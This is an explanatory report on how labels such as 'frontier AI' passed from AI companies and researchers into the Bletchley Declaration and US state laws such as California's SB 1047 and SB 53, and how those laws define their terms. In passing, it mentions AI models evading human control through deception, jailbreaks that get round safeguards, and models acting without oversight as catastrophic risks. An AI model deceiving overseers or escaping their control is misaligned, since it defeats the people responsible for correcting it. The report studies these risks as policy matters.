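# How labels promoted by AI companies came to frame AI governance: "frontier AI", "responsible scaling", "sovereign AI" and "AGI"

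## How can anyone tell whether a word shaped a policy?

Laws, budgets, contracts and international declarations on artificial intelligence (AI) now use several labels that AI companies coined or promoted. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general models at a given time. "Responsible scaling" is a developer's commitment to add safeguards as its models reach set levels of dangerous capability. "Sovereign AI" is the idea that a country should control the computing, data and models behind the AI it uses. "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Most of these labels have more than one definition, and companies did not invent them all.

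Some critics think AI companies have too much influence over this vocabulary. Keller (2024), in *Beyond the Buzz*, argued that commercial institutions define most of AI's categories and that busy policymakers repeat them without checking them. He pointed to the US Senate's closed-door meetings on AI in autumn 2023, where industry figures dominated the guest list, and to speeches by Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden. He may well be right, but evidence that officials use a company's words is not enough to show that the words changed what the officials did.

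### What a frame does

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) described framing as a matter of selection and salience, which means picking out some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. People can use a frame to define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though many frames do only some of this. His example was American news during the cold war, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

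Consider one sentence about AI, written two ways:

- "Frontier models may soon develop dangerous capabilities, so the laboratories that build them must test them with care."
- "Companies are selling AI products that nobody has checked, so regulators must test them before they go on sale."

Both sentences could be true of the same model at the same time. In the one about frontier models, the problem is a future capability caused by technical progress, and the builders appear as guardians who can do the testing themselves. In the one about products, the problem is already on the market because of a commercial decision, and the remedy is an outside inspector. Someone who read only the first would miss the commercial motive, and someone who read only the second would miss the chance that next year's model will be more dangerous. Entman thought such omissions might guide an audience as much as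 what a frame includes.

Wording can have a large effect on people's choices. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option read "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it, compared with 22% when the same option read "400 people will die". A single term can also frame an issue. Entman noted that once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses a different one may lose credibility or confuse the audience.

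He also warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone. That caution applies to lawmaking because legislators hear from lawyers, officials and rival lobbyists, each with a preferred wording, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's subjects read one short question.

### Four stages, and the evidence for each

A term's passage into law has four stages: coining, promotion, adoption and codification. Each leaves different traces.

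A term is coined when it is first used on record, and the evidence is a dated text. The date is always provisional, because someone may find an earlier text. In *From Carbon Markets to Carbon Morality*, Koteyko, Thelwall and Nerlich tracked 34 phrases built on the word "carbon" across the web. Their search engine often dated a page by its last change, and many old pages had vanished, so they checked its results against a news archive.

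Promotion means that an interested party spreads the term. Advertisements, speeches, policy papers and spending records can document it. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, compared 180 of the oil company's documents by computer and found that in public it overemphasised some terms and avoided others. That is good evidence of what ExxonMobil stressed, but not of whether anybody in government took up the emphasis.

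Adoption begins when a government uses the term, and matching wording can then help show where the government got it. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts the runs of five, eight and ten words that pairs of school-guidance documents share. One example of copying involves West Virginia, Utah and a template from TeachAI, an education initiative. The counts do not show who copied whom, so a researcher also needs dates or an acknowledgement. Political scientists apply similar methods to bills. They collect the "model" legislation that organisations draft and search large bodies of legislation for the same text, as *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) explains. Longer matches are much stronger evidence, because two offices could easily arrive at "frontier AI" separately but are unlikely to write the same thirty-word definition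 by chance. Shared authors are another trace, for instance when a researcher signs a company's paper and, months later, a ministry's.

Codification happens when binding law defines the term. This stage has the most direct consequences and is the easiest to document because the definition is in the statute.

### Why the legal definition matters most

A statutory definition settles whom a law covers. A bill's title rarely does, and a minister can use a label in a speech without obliging anyone to do anything. The Institute for Law and AI's review of the field's terms, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, explains that definitions set both the scope of a law and the authority of the agency that enforces it. If a statute leaves a term undefined, courts in many countries will give it its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what the experts who proposed it meant.

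Two of the review's examples show how a definition can go wrong. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it defined by a fixed speed. Ordinary machines soon reached that speed, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit.

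AI laws face the same difficulty, and several rely on two technical ideas, one of which is the foundation model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) quotes a definition from Stanford researchers, which covers any model that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a translation tool may all run on the same foundation model.

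The other is training compute. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, as it works through a huge body of text or other data. Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations this takes. For language models, engineers often estimate it as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10^25 operations.

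A compute threshold is a legal cut-off set at such a number. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 operations, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes as a trigger for legal coverage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The model in the example is above the European threshold but below the Californian one, so it would not be a frontier model under Californian law even if its maker called it one.

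Compute appeals to legislators partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is nothing yet to test. But it is only a proxy for danger. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) warns that compute thresholds become outdated quickly and miss systems that reach similarly worrying results by other means. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It says these models were plainly at the frontier, but thresholds designed before they arrived would not have caught them.

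### A crowded vocabulary

Legislators had many other terms to choose from. In a review, the Institute for Law and AI found 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It grouped them by whether they emphasise the form of the system ("AGI", "foundation model"), the technical route to it ("seed AI"), its effects on society ("transformative AI"), or its dangerous or otherwise critical capabilities ("rogue AI").

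People define "frontier model" in at least three ways: by training compute, by comparison with the best existing models, or by specific dangerous capabilities. It therefore does not fit neatly into any one of these groups. Under the comparative definition, a dangerous model drops out of the category once better ones appear, even though it is just as dangerous as before. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the state's expert group on AI policy, records that some people who commented on its draft were confused by the terms "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence".

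When dozens of labels are available, a government's choice of one calls for an explanation, which helps anyone tracing influence. But a shared word is weak evidence by itself, since a legislature can adopt a company's label and give it a different meaning.

### Three explanations for a term's spread

Suppose a company starts using a phrase in May and a government uses it in November. The dates alone don't show why the government adopted it. The company may have pushed it, or officials may have found it convenient, because a new label can justify a new office, a budget or a summit. The company and the government may also have got the phrase from the same experts. Or an outside event, such as the release of a popular product, may have led everyone to look for a word at the same time.

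Other records can distinguish between these explanations. If the company's effort was decisive, its wording should appear in lobbying submissions and then in drafts that previously lacked it. Internal strategy papers would be even better evidence. Signs that officials adopted the term for convenience include using it before any contact with the company, weighing it against alternatives in their own memos, or using it for a purpose the company dislikes. If the term came from shared experts, the company's paper and the government's will tend to have authors or advisers in common and cite the same earlier work.

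Comparing governments also helps. If several governments met the same corporate campaign and only some adopted the term, the campaign cannot be the whole explanation. More than one explanation can also be true. For example, a company might employ an expert and publicise the expert's phrase, and a minister who needs a term might then adopt it.

Proof that a company supplied the word would not show whether the policy would have differed under another name, which is harder to establish. The best evidence of that is a change in which firms the policy covers, what duties it imposes, or what it spends money on.

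### A precedent: BP and the "carbon footprint"

The oil company BP's use of "carbon footprint" is a well-documented case from another industry, and people still dispute several parts of it.

The carbon footprint grew out of the "ecological footprint", which William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel created at the University of British Columbia in the early 1990s, according to Clayton's *Are You a Climate Culprit?*. Geoffrey Supran, who studies the oil industry's messaging at the University of Miami, said in WBUR's *How Big Oil helped push the idea of a 'carbon footprint'* (2023) that BP had seemingly coined the carbon version, "or at least introduced and popularized" it, in a 2004 to 2006 campaign. He was right to qualify the claim, because the term predates the campaign. Martin's *Carbon footprint* quotes a BBC food magazine that wrote of a carbon "footprint" in April 1999, and Koteyko and colleagues,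 citing the *Oxford English Dictionary*, also date the term to about that year.

BP clearly promoted the term "carbon footprint". Its advertisement *What on earth is a carbon footprint?* (2004) told readers that every person in the world has one, gave laundry and the school run as examples, and invited them to work out their household's total. In Entman's terms, the advertisement framed daily life as the cause and household restraint as the remedy. It also invited readers to see how BP was reducing its own footprint. According to Supran, BP was spending more than $100 million a year on the wider rebranding.

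The motive is less certain. Supran believes the campaign shifted responsibility onto individuals, but he conceded that researchers are still looking for "smoking gun" documents. A former account executive on the campaign told Clayton that BP wanted people to talk about how the company was confronting climate change. A BP spokesman told her that BP has no records or staff that could explain the decision.

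BP also denies the effect. It told WBUR that campaign groups, governments and news organisations had popularised carbon calculators before it offered one in about 2005. But Clayton reports that Google searches for "carbon footprint" barely registered before the advertisements and rose sharply during the campaign, and Oxford's dictionary-makers named the phrase their UK word of the year for 2007. Google's public search data begins only in 2004, so there is little from before the campaign to compare. World Wide Words' *Carbon footprint* links the surge of interest instead to the UN climate panel's report of February 2007. BP very probably helped to spread a phrase that already existed, but these figures are not enough to tell how much of the spread it caused.

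The term "carbon footprint" was already in wide use when Wiedmann and Minx (2007), in *A Definition of 'Carbon Footprint'*, proposed a precise meaning in June 2007. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1542 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which governs batteries, later defined it in law as the greenhouse gas emissions and removals in a product system, expressed as carbon dioxide equivalents. For electric vehicle batteries and several other kinds, the regulation provides for a declared footprint, then a label and eventually a legal maximum, on dates that depend on further acts by the European Commission. It makes the businesses that make and sell the batteries responsible, whereas BP's advertisement had asked households to measure their own footprints.

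## How did "frontier AI" become the subject of a world summit?

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of "frontier AI" at the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England. Seven months earlier, the British government had called the same kind of technology "foundation models" when it set up a taskforce for it.

### Earlier uses of the phrase

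Shortly before the summit, Jack Stilgoe, a British academic who works on responsible AI, complained that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and said that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked him for a source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in a July 2023 paper with a few authors from OpenAI and more from elsewhere, and he understood that the phrase was older.

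Brigitte Nerlich, one of the researchers who had tracked the "carbon" phrases, saw the exchange and searched for uses of "frontier AI", as she described in Making Science Public's blog post *Frontier AI* (2023). In the news database Nexis, she found it as a phrase of its own from about 2018. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that China's science minister wanted to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, *CIO* magazine wrote that China was ahead in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Scopus, a database of academic articles, had only nine results, the oldest a 2019 article by Chinese authors on AI in medicine.

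These writers used "frontier" to mean leading-edge research and did not suggest a class of dangerous models. "Frontier" is also a common English translation of the Chinese word for such research, so the Chinese examples probably arose separately from the later Western usage. Nerlich noted that the question needed more work. News and journal databases would also miss much of what companies put on their own websites.

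Companies were using the word "frontier" before July 2023. In March, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in an essay on its safety views that the need to study "frontier" AI systems was a main reason it existed. In May, a paper on testing for extreme risks, led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, focused on models "at the frontier". *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people who talk to policymakers, lists that paper among its examples. It also quotes a specialist who recalled that Microsoft's policy paper of the same month had used "highly capable foundation model" for nearly the same thing. When Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, his government mentioned risks from "frontier systems".

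So Stilgoe was probably wrong that OpenAI coined the phrase. His claim is more defensible if he meant the definition, because OpenAI's staff had a large part in writing it.

### The July 2023 paper

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined "what we term 'frontier AI' models" as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" severe enough to threaten public safety. Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

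They used the word "could" to include models that might turn out to be harmless, because many of the precautions they proposed have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. They did not think the models then on the market had such capabilities, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. They left out narrow systems, even dangerous ones. They thought separate, targeted rules were needed for a tool like the drug-discovery program that produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules when a research group set it to look for poisons.

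The paper suggested starting the search for candidate models with those trained using a very large amount of computation. A footnote gave 10^26 operations as a level that perhaps no model had yet reached. The paper acknowledged that its definition was not precise enough for a regulator to use.

Their case for a separate category rested on three problems:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's average performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computation, but particular skills can appear abruptly. (Some researchers dispute this, as the paper acknowledged.) Users also keep finding new abilities after release, for instance by simply telling a model to reason step by step.
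- **Deployment safety.** Nobody knows how to make a model refuse every harmful request. Users "jailbreak" models with prompts that get around the safeguards, and the same piece of copywriting may be an office memo or propaganda, depending on who asked for it.
- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one is cheap. Within a week of Meta's announcement of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users had posted it online against the terms of its release. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 adapting it to imitate ChatGPT.

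Many AI rules existing or proposed at the time focused on where organisations used AI, such as in policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argued that this approach would miss the worst cases. If a dangerous ability can go unnoticed in a general model, and criminals can get hold of that model, supervising hospitals and police forces will not help much. They argued that regulators would have to deal with the developer, starting while the model was still in training. In Entman's terms, they framed the model as the cause of the problem and oversight of its developers as the remedy.

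"Frontier AI Regulation" argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and proposed fairly strong oversight. Governments would help to set safety standards, require developers to register and report on their work, protect whistleblowers, and give an authority the power to punish violations. The paper also discussed requiring licences to release frontier models, and perhaps to develop them. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide how to release it, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

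Eight of the paper's 24 authors were affiliated with AI developers: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft, and one with Cohere For AI, Cohere's research lab. The others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, so Ó hÉigeartaigh was right that most of the authors worked elsewhere. But it is fair to say that a think tank and OpenAI wrote the definition, with help from many others. The paper credits only three people with writing, research and convening the group: Markus Anderljung of the think tank, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. OpenAI also published the paper on its own website.

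Anderljung later claimed the term for the group. In another article titled *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), he and Korinek wrote that "we introduced the term" for models that are both at the frontier and possibly dangerous. The group did introduce that combined meaning, but not the word itself.

### Four companies found a Forum

On 26 July, less than three weeks after the paper appeared, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. According to the joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, it would advance safety research and develop tests, benchmarks and a public library of solutions. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, written for *Fortune*, Confino (2023) described it as a trade organisation and perhaps the first true AI lobby. The forum could do both safety work and lobbying, since a body that writes an industry's testing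 standards will also have views on which tests the law should require.

The companies' own definition, as reported in IAPP's *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*, covered large models that can do many kinds of task and whose abilities go beyond those "currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every existing model, since none can exceed the most advanced ones. The companies presumably meant the next generation, as Anderljung and colleagues had, but they defined it only by its greater abilities, without mentioning danger.

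By this time the White House had used the word too, in a document that July listing safety commitments from leading AI companies. According to the guide for people who talk to policymakers, "frontier" seemed to be popular in Washington, at least among Democrats, for whom it recalled John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the more recent Endless Frontier Act. It also suggested discovery. But the guide warned that industry had converged on the term, so anyone who used it might sound more sympathetic to industry than they were.

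### The taskforce that changed its name

The British taskforce began as something close to industrial policy. Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023 in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. It would build "sovereign" national capabilities and spread the use of AI through the economy. It would spend its initial £100 million on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The government cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth. Safety was part of the plan from the start, but ministers presented it largely as a way to earn the trust of businesses and the public.

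In June the emphasis shifted towards the risks of AI. Sunak announced the summit during a visit to Washington, shortly after his adviser Matt Clifford had warned that AI might be able to "kill many humans" within two years. He also chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently written a newspaper article about "God-like AI". The UK government said in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the taskforce would study the risks of AI, do safety research and inform international "guardrails".

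The government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Ministers told Parliament that the change acknowledged its role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI" (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). The taskforce's purpose had already turned towards safety in June, so the new name cannot have caused that shift, though it may have helped to make it last. The same statement still promised to pursue the older aims of strengthening British AI capability and finding uses for frontier models in the public sector.

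On the summit's second day, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would test the safety of emerging types of AI, and advertised the backing of leading AI companies. The science and technology department kept the work on public services and national capability. In February 2025, a Labour government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In less than two years, the body had been named after a technology, then the most advanced form of that technology, then safety, and then security.

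### Twenty matching words

The September renaming suits the matching method because it came with a government definition. GovAI had published Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's summary of the July paper on 10 July. The summary is also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, but its wording differs slightly from the paper's. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) quotes the government's version. The passages below show where the three texts differ.

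| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Paper, 6 July 2023 | "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks" |
| GovAI post, 10 July 2023 | "could have dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten" |
| UK government, 7 September 2023 | "could have dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten" |

The post and the government's definition share a run of twenty words, from "highly capable" to "global security", including a comma. The paper's introduction is closer to the post's wording than its abstract is, but it still uses the phrase "pose severe risks". O'Callaghan (2023), in *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats*, reported the same definition later in September. Nerlich had also noticed the resemblance.

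The match is so long that an official almost certainly copied GovAI's post or worked from something its writers had supplied. The writers certainly had the taskforce in mind, because one of the open questions at the end of their post was how their scheme would fit into it. The match does not show who passed the words on, or whether anyone in government considered other definitions.

The government's immediate source for the definition was a post by GovAI, a research organisation, summarising a paper that AI companies had co-authored. GovAI's writers acknowledged the companies' involvement, saying that company authors "naturally" raised concerns about bias and that such suspicion was healthy. People also moved between these institutions. Leung, one of the two OpenAI staff who had led the work on the paper, later became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute. That appointment came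 after the government had adopted the definition, so it cannot explain the wording, but it fits the explanation that a company and a government draw on the same small group of experts.

### What happened to the danger clause

The UK government soon changed its definition of frontier AI. On 26 September, less than three weeks after the renaming, it published an introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit*, which defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government said this definition built on those from "civil society and corporate actors".

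The new text dropped the clause about threatening public safety and resembled the Frontier Model Forum's. Both contain the phrase "can perform a wide variety of tasks", and both compare a model with the most advanced ones. Seven shared words would be weak evidence of copying on their own, but the government acknowledged that it had used corporate definitions, so the Forum's text is a likely source.

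| Text (2023) | Must the model be potentially dangerous? | How must it compare with the best models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Yes | Not part of the definition |
| Frontier Model Forum, July | No | Exceed them |
| Taskforce renaming, September | Yes | Not part of the definition |
| Summit introduction, September | Only if it is narrow AI | Match or exceed them |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | Only if it is narrow AI | Match or exceed them |

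The change removed a clause that was awkward for industry, but it also brought the companies' existing products into the discussion. ChatGPT and its rivals were probably not frontier AI under the July definition, since the July paper reported no sign that deployed models had the relevant capabilities. The summit's definition clearly covered them, and the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit, named the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as current examples. The change also had a diplomatic advantage, because a definition that required danger would have forced 28 governments to agree on which models were dangerous before they could agree on what they were discussing.

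The final text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines the frontier as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, "as well as relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". This moved the danger test from general-purpose models, which now qualified on capability alone, to the narrow systems that Anderljung and colleagues had left out.

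A few lines later, the signatories wrote of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of these models, and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern. The July definition had made danger a condition for counting as frontier AI, so a developer could argue that its model was safe and therefore outside the category. Under the Declaration, a harmless model still counts if it is among the most capable, while a dangerous model that is less capable than the leading ones does not, unless it qualifies as narrow AI.

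The law firm Bristows, in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, traced much of the summit's focus to the July paper. That seems right for the subject and the list of dangers, but the paper's remedies had less influence. The Declaration gives frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about how they measure and reduce harmful capabilities. It does not create a licence, a register or a power to punish. It also encourages countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

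### The word at later summits

The UK government's summary of the Bletchley summit named South Korea and France as the next hosts. The word "frontier" was most prominent at Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments define frontier AI in almost the same words as the Bletchley papers. The British government had based that definition partly on corporate ones, and companies were now adopting it with official approval.

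The next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, without "safety" in the name. Its closing statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and although it commended the work at Bletchley and Seoul, it did not organise its priorities around frontier models. The United States and Britain declined to sign, and the British government complained that the statement did not adequately address national security. France was more interested in investment, open models and the public good, and the British category of "frontier AI" did not serve that agenda.

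The term "frontier" returned at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where Indian and foreign developers made voluntary "frontier AI" commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages. By then the word could just mean the leading developers, and a government could use it to ask them for things that had little to do with preventing catastrophe.

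### Objections to the term, and a defence

Gina Helfrich, who works on technology ethics at the University of Edinburgh, made the fullest case for rejecting the term in "The harms of terminology", a 2024 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*. She objected that the metaphor recalls the colonial frontier, which settlers treated as empty and free to claim although other people lived there. In her view, the word makes companies look like pioneers and hides the people whose work, data and land they use. She also argued that the term draws attention to speculative future systems and away from the harm existing ones do.

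The point about the metaphor is hard to test. The guide for people who talk to policymakers records one person who associated "frontier" with American expansion and colonialism, but also the word's appeal in Washington. Nerlich compared the word to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, because it can suggest innovation or existential danger. That ambiguity suited an industry that wanted to appear both advanced and careful, and a plainer term such as "high-risk models" would lose it.

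There is more evidence on how the label affected attention. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued before the summit that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would exclude every existing AI system. That was a fair criticism of the July definition, and the government's September revision partly answered it. The October discussion paper also had sections on job losses, bias and the degradation of public information, and it listed concentrated market power among the factors that make risks worse. But it discussed these as effects of frontier models. An algorithm that wrongly denies someone a benefit payment is usually a simple program and would not qualify as frontier AI, however much damage it does. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls to widen the scope for similar reasons weeks before the event. The Declaration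 calls bias, privacy and fairness "critically important" in its opening paragraphs but sets out an agenda only for frontier risk.

Defenders of the category say it should be narrow because rules for all foundation models could burden thousands of developers who pose no unusual danger. Anderljung and colleagues expected a frontier model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computation alone, so their rules would apply to a handful of rich companies without requiring licences from start-ups or university labs. They also regarded the open release of ordinary models as a public good and wanted more caution only for frontier ones.

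How long small developers would remain exempt depends on the definition. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes a frontier that moves with the state of the art from one set by a level of risk. A risk-based category will gradually come to include models far behind the best, and some of these will come from small firms as training becomes cheaper. If the frontier moves, small firms stay outside it, but older dangerous models drop out too. The defence is therefore strongest under the Bletchley type of definition, which is the weaker one for safety.

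Even a rule that exempts small firms might harm competition. Anderljung and Korinek conceded in 2024 that burdens on the most advanced developers could concentrate the market for their systems further, because fewer companies could afford to enter it. They proposed subsidies for smaller players and the use of antitrust law, neither of which was on the agenda agreed at Bletchley.

### Who gained from the summit

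The British government probably gained most. It had little prospect of building the leading models. According to an essay on British policy for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Britain had 1.4% of the world's computing capacity. Its share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2%, or 1.9% without DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google. Britain could still convene the companies and test their models. "Frontier AI" described a subject on which it could lead, and gave Sunak a summit that both the United States and China attended and an institute that outlasted his government.

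Researchers who worked on extreme risks also benefited. Their concern, previously a minority interest, now had an official name, a budget and jobs. The taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had called for more investment in safety, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on keeping AI systems under human control.

The result was mixed for the companies. They got a seat at the summit, took on no legal duties, and were called frontier developers, which by definition placed them among the best. But they had also agreed that their own products might be catastrophically dangerous, and a government was hiring people who could check whether they were. Computer Weekly reported that the taskforce wanted neutral testing so that firms would not be marking "their own homework".

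That check depended on the leading companies' cooperation, because the taskforce worked through partnerships with them and the summit gave the new institute no legal power to demand a model or stop its release. According to the essay for AI Now, the institute risked providing "voluntary services to large incumbent companies".

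## Whom does "frontier" cover in American law?

The Bletchley Declaration defined frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. That was enough for a summit, where the definition was not binding, but a law needs a test that companies can apply in advance. A developer planning a training run has to know whether it will have to send the state a report when the run ends, and it cannot know what its rivals will have released by then.

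American legislators solved this problem with a fixed number. Three states now define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in a footnote to Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 paper. The main 2026 House proposals use the same threshold.

### SB 1047 and its "covered models"

California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 was called the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, but its duties applied to developers of "covered models". The Institute for Law and AI compares two versions of that term in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

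The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with enough computation that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model that had crossed that line in 2024. The performance test was meant to cover future models that needed less computation, such as a 2028 model that matched the best models of 2024 with a tenth of the computation.

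Critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly replaced the performance test with a cost threshold. In the final text, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million at market rates. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar thresholds.

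The price test made no difference in 2024, because any training run of that size cost more than $100 million. But computation gets cheaper, so the test would have exempted more and more models over time. The final version thus excluded models that were cheap to train, whereas the May version had covered powerful models even if they took little computation to train.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight. Developers would have had to be able to shut down a covered model and to take reasonable care to prevent such harms.

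### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

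He had a point about specialised models. The drug-discovery program that produced some 40,000 candidate poisons was a narrow tool, far too small to meet any of these thresholds. But that is a reason to add a category for such tools, not evidence that large general models need no rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for instance, set a separate and much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

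His point about settings is harder to reconcile with the bill's purpose. A hospital or an employer can say what it uses a model for, but someone who wants help with a weapon will not, and the developer of a general model may not know that it can provide such help. Rules based on use would therefore miss much of what SB 1047 was meant to prevent, although they would cover many harms that it ignored.

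Exactly a year later, Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which drew on a report by a working group on frontier models that he had convened after the veto. A California Assembly analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Yet it has the same 10^26 threshold and, as written, covers even fewer specialised models. SB 1047 could apply to any kind of AI model above its thresholds, whereas SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which must be "designed for generality of output".

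The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill because it set its threshold by size, then signed SB 53, which set the threshold in the same place. This suggests that he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models they covered.

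### One definition in three states

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". That total includes the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and other material modifications. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun training one. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

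According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, and Newsom presented it as a model for others. It has been in force since January 2026.

The law's other important term is "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute significantly to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to property damage above $1 billion, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

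- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and model output if much the same information is publicly available elsewhere. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also would not apply if a flawed model wrongly refused loans to a million people, because it covers deaths, injuries and destroyed or stolen property.

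The July 2023 paper defined "frontier" models partly by their potential danger. The state laws use computation to determine which developers they cover, and catastrophic risk to determine what those developers must assess and report. A harmless model can therefore qualify, as it can under the Bletchley Declaration, but a state cannot apply the law to a dangerous model if its training used too little computation to meet the threshold.

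New York began with a different test. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced the original text with one modelled on California's and dropped the cost test.

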